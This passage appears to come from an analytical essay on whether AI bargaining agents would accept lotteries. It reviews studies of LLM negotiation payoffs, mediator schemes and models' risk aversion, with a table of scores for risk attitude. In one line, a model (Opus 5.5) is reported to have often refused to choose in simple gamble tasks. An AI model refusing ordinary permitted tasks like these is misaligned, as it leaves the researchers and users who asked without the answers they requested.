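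Madmon and Tennenholtz also used real data from negotiations in which language models took turns making offers. The data include the average payoff to each side for every pairing of 13 models. They used these averages as the payoffs in a game where two owners, Alice and Bob, each pick a model. In the only Nash equilibrium, Alice picks Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Bob picks Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a total payoff of about 0.073. A mediator could instead draw a pair of models at random, recommend one to each owner, and pay small bonuses for following the advice. The best such scheme raises the total to 0.095, or 0.088 after subtracting the bonuses.

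Nobody has run this scheme with real owners or agents, and some of the gain depends on the bonuses. Limiting Alice and Bob to most of Google's Gemini models would raise the total by 11%, compared with about 20% for the random scheme after bonuses. The random draw selects who bargains but doesn't determine what deal they reach.

None of these studies had bargaining agents produce a random draw together and then accept the deal it picked. Foster's models drew their numbers alone, and the mediators in *CoopEval* didn't need to draw lots. In the chip-trading experiment of Qian and colleagues, software chose at random between two willing partners, but the players couldn't decide whether to use that draw or set its odds.

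### Would a language model accept a lottery?

There is more evidence on how language models value gambles that someone else offers them. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, had models choose between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure number of tokens, and varied the sure amount to find the point at which each model switched. A model that takes a sure 10 but refuses a sure 9 scores about 9.5, which the paper counts as risk-neutral. A lower score means the model is risk-averse.

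Among OpenAI's full-size models, GPT-4.1 scored 7.57, GPT-5.1 scored 9.29 and GPT-5.6 scored 9.49. Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are more likely to calculate each option's average payoff and choose the larger one. Older models came closer to neutral when they could reason before answering or see all the choices together, both of which make that calculation easier.

Some models became more cautious when they were choosing for a person:

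| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |

Higher stakes also made several models more cautious. Offered an even chance of $5 or $15, Claude Opus 5 valued the gamble at about 5% less than its average of $10. When the prizes were a million times larger, this discount rose to about 15%, so the model would have accepted roughly $8.5 million for certain over a gamble averaging $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol's discount rose from zero to about 8%. Opus 5 also changed its answers more than other leading models when the researchers reworded the question or presented it differently. Its successor, Opus 5.5, was much more risk-averse and often refused to choose.

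An agent with these attitudes would have some reason to prefer a guaranteed split to a lottery, especially if it represented a person and the stakes were high. But risk aversion would make no difference if the agents were drawing lots for a painting they could neither divide nor sell.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found risk aversion in all twelve models they tested. The models chose between investments described by their average return and its standard deviation (how much the return varies). The most risk-averse model penalised risk almost four times as heavily as the least risk-averse. These estimates imply that, given a choice between a return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10% and a return of 10% with a standard deviation of 30%, the most risk-averse model would choose the first and the least risk-averse would choose the second.

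These results conflict only partly with the near-neutral scores of newer models, because Buchanan and Foster tested mostly older models and made them answer immediately, with a single letter. They also showed that further training can give a model a chosen attitude to risk, so developers could decide how readily an agent accepts a lottery.

Neither study tests the independence axiom, on which expected utility depends. Buchanan and Foster test a different condition, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. They found that adding a third investment, clearly worse than one of the original two, changed how strongly the models preferred one of those two. A test of the axiom would have to compare a model's choices between two lotteries before and after each is mixed with the same third lottery. This usually requires odds other than the even ones that Mikaelson and colleagues used. Their main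 gamble can't distinguish the square-root agent, which maximises expected utility, from the pessimist, which doesn't, because both value an even chance of £100 at £25.
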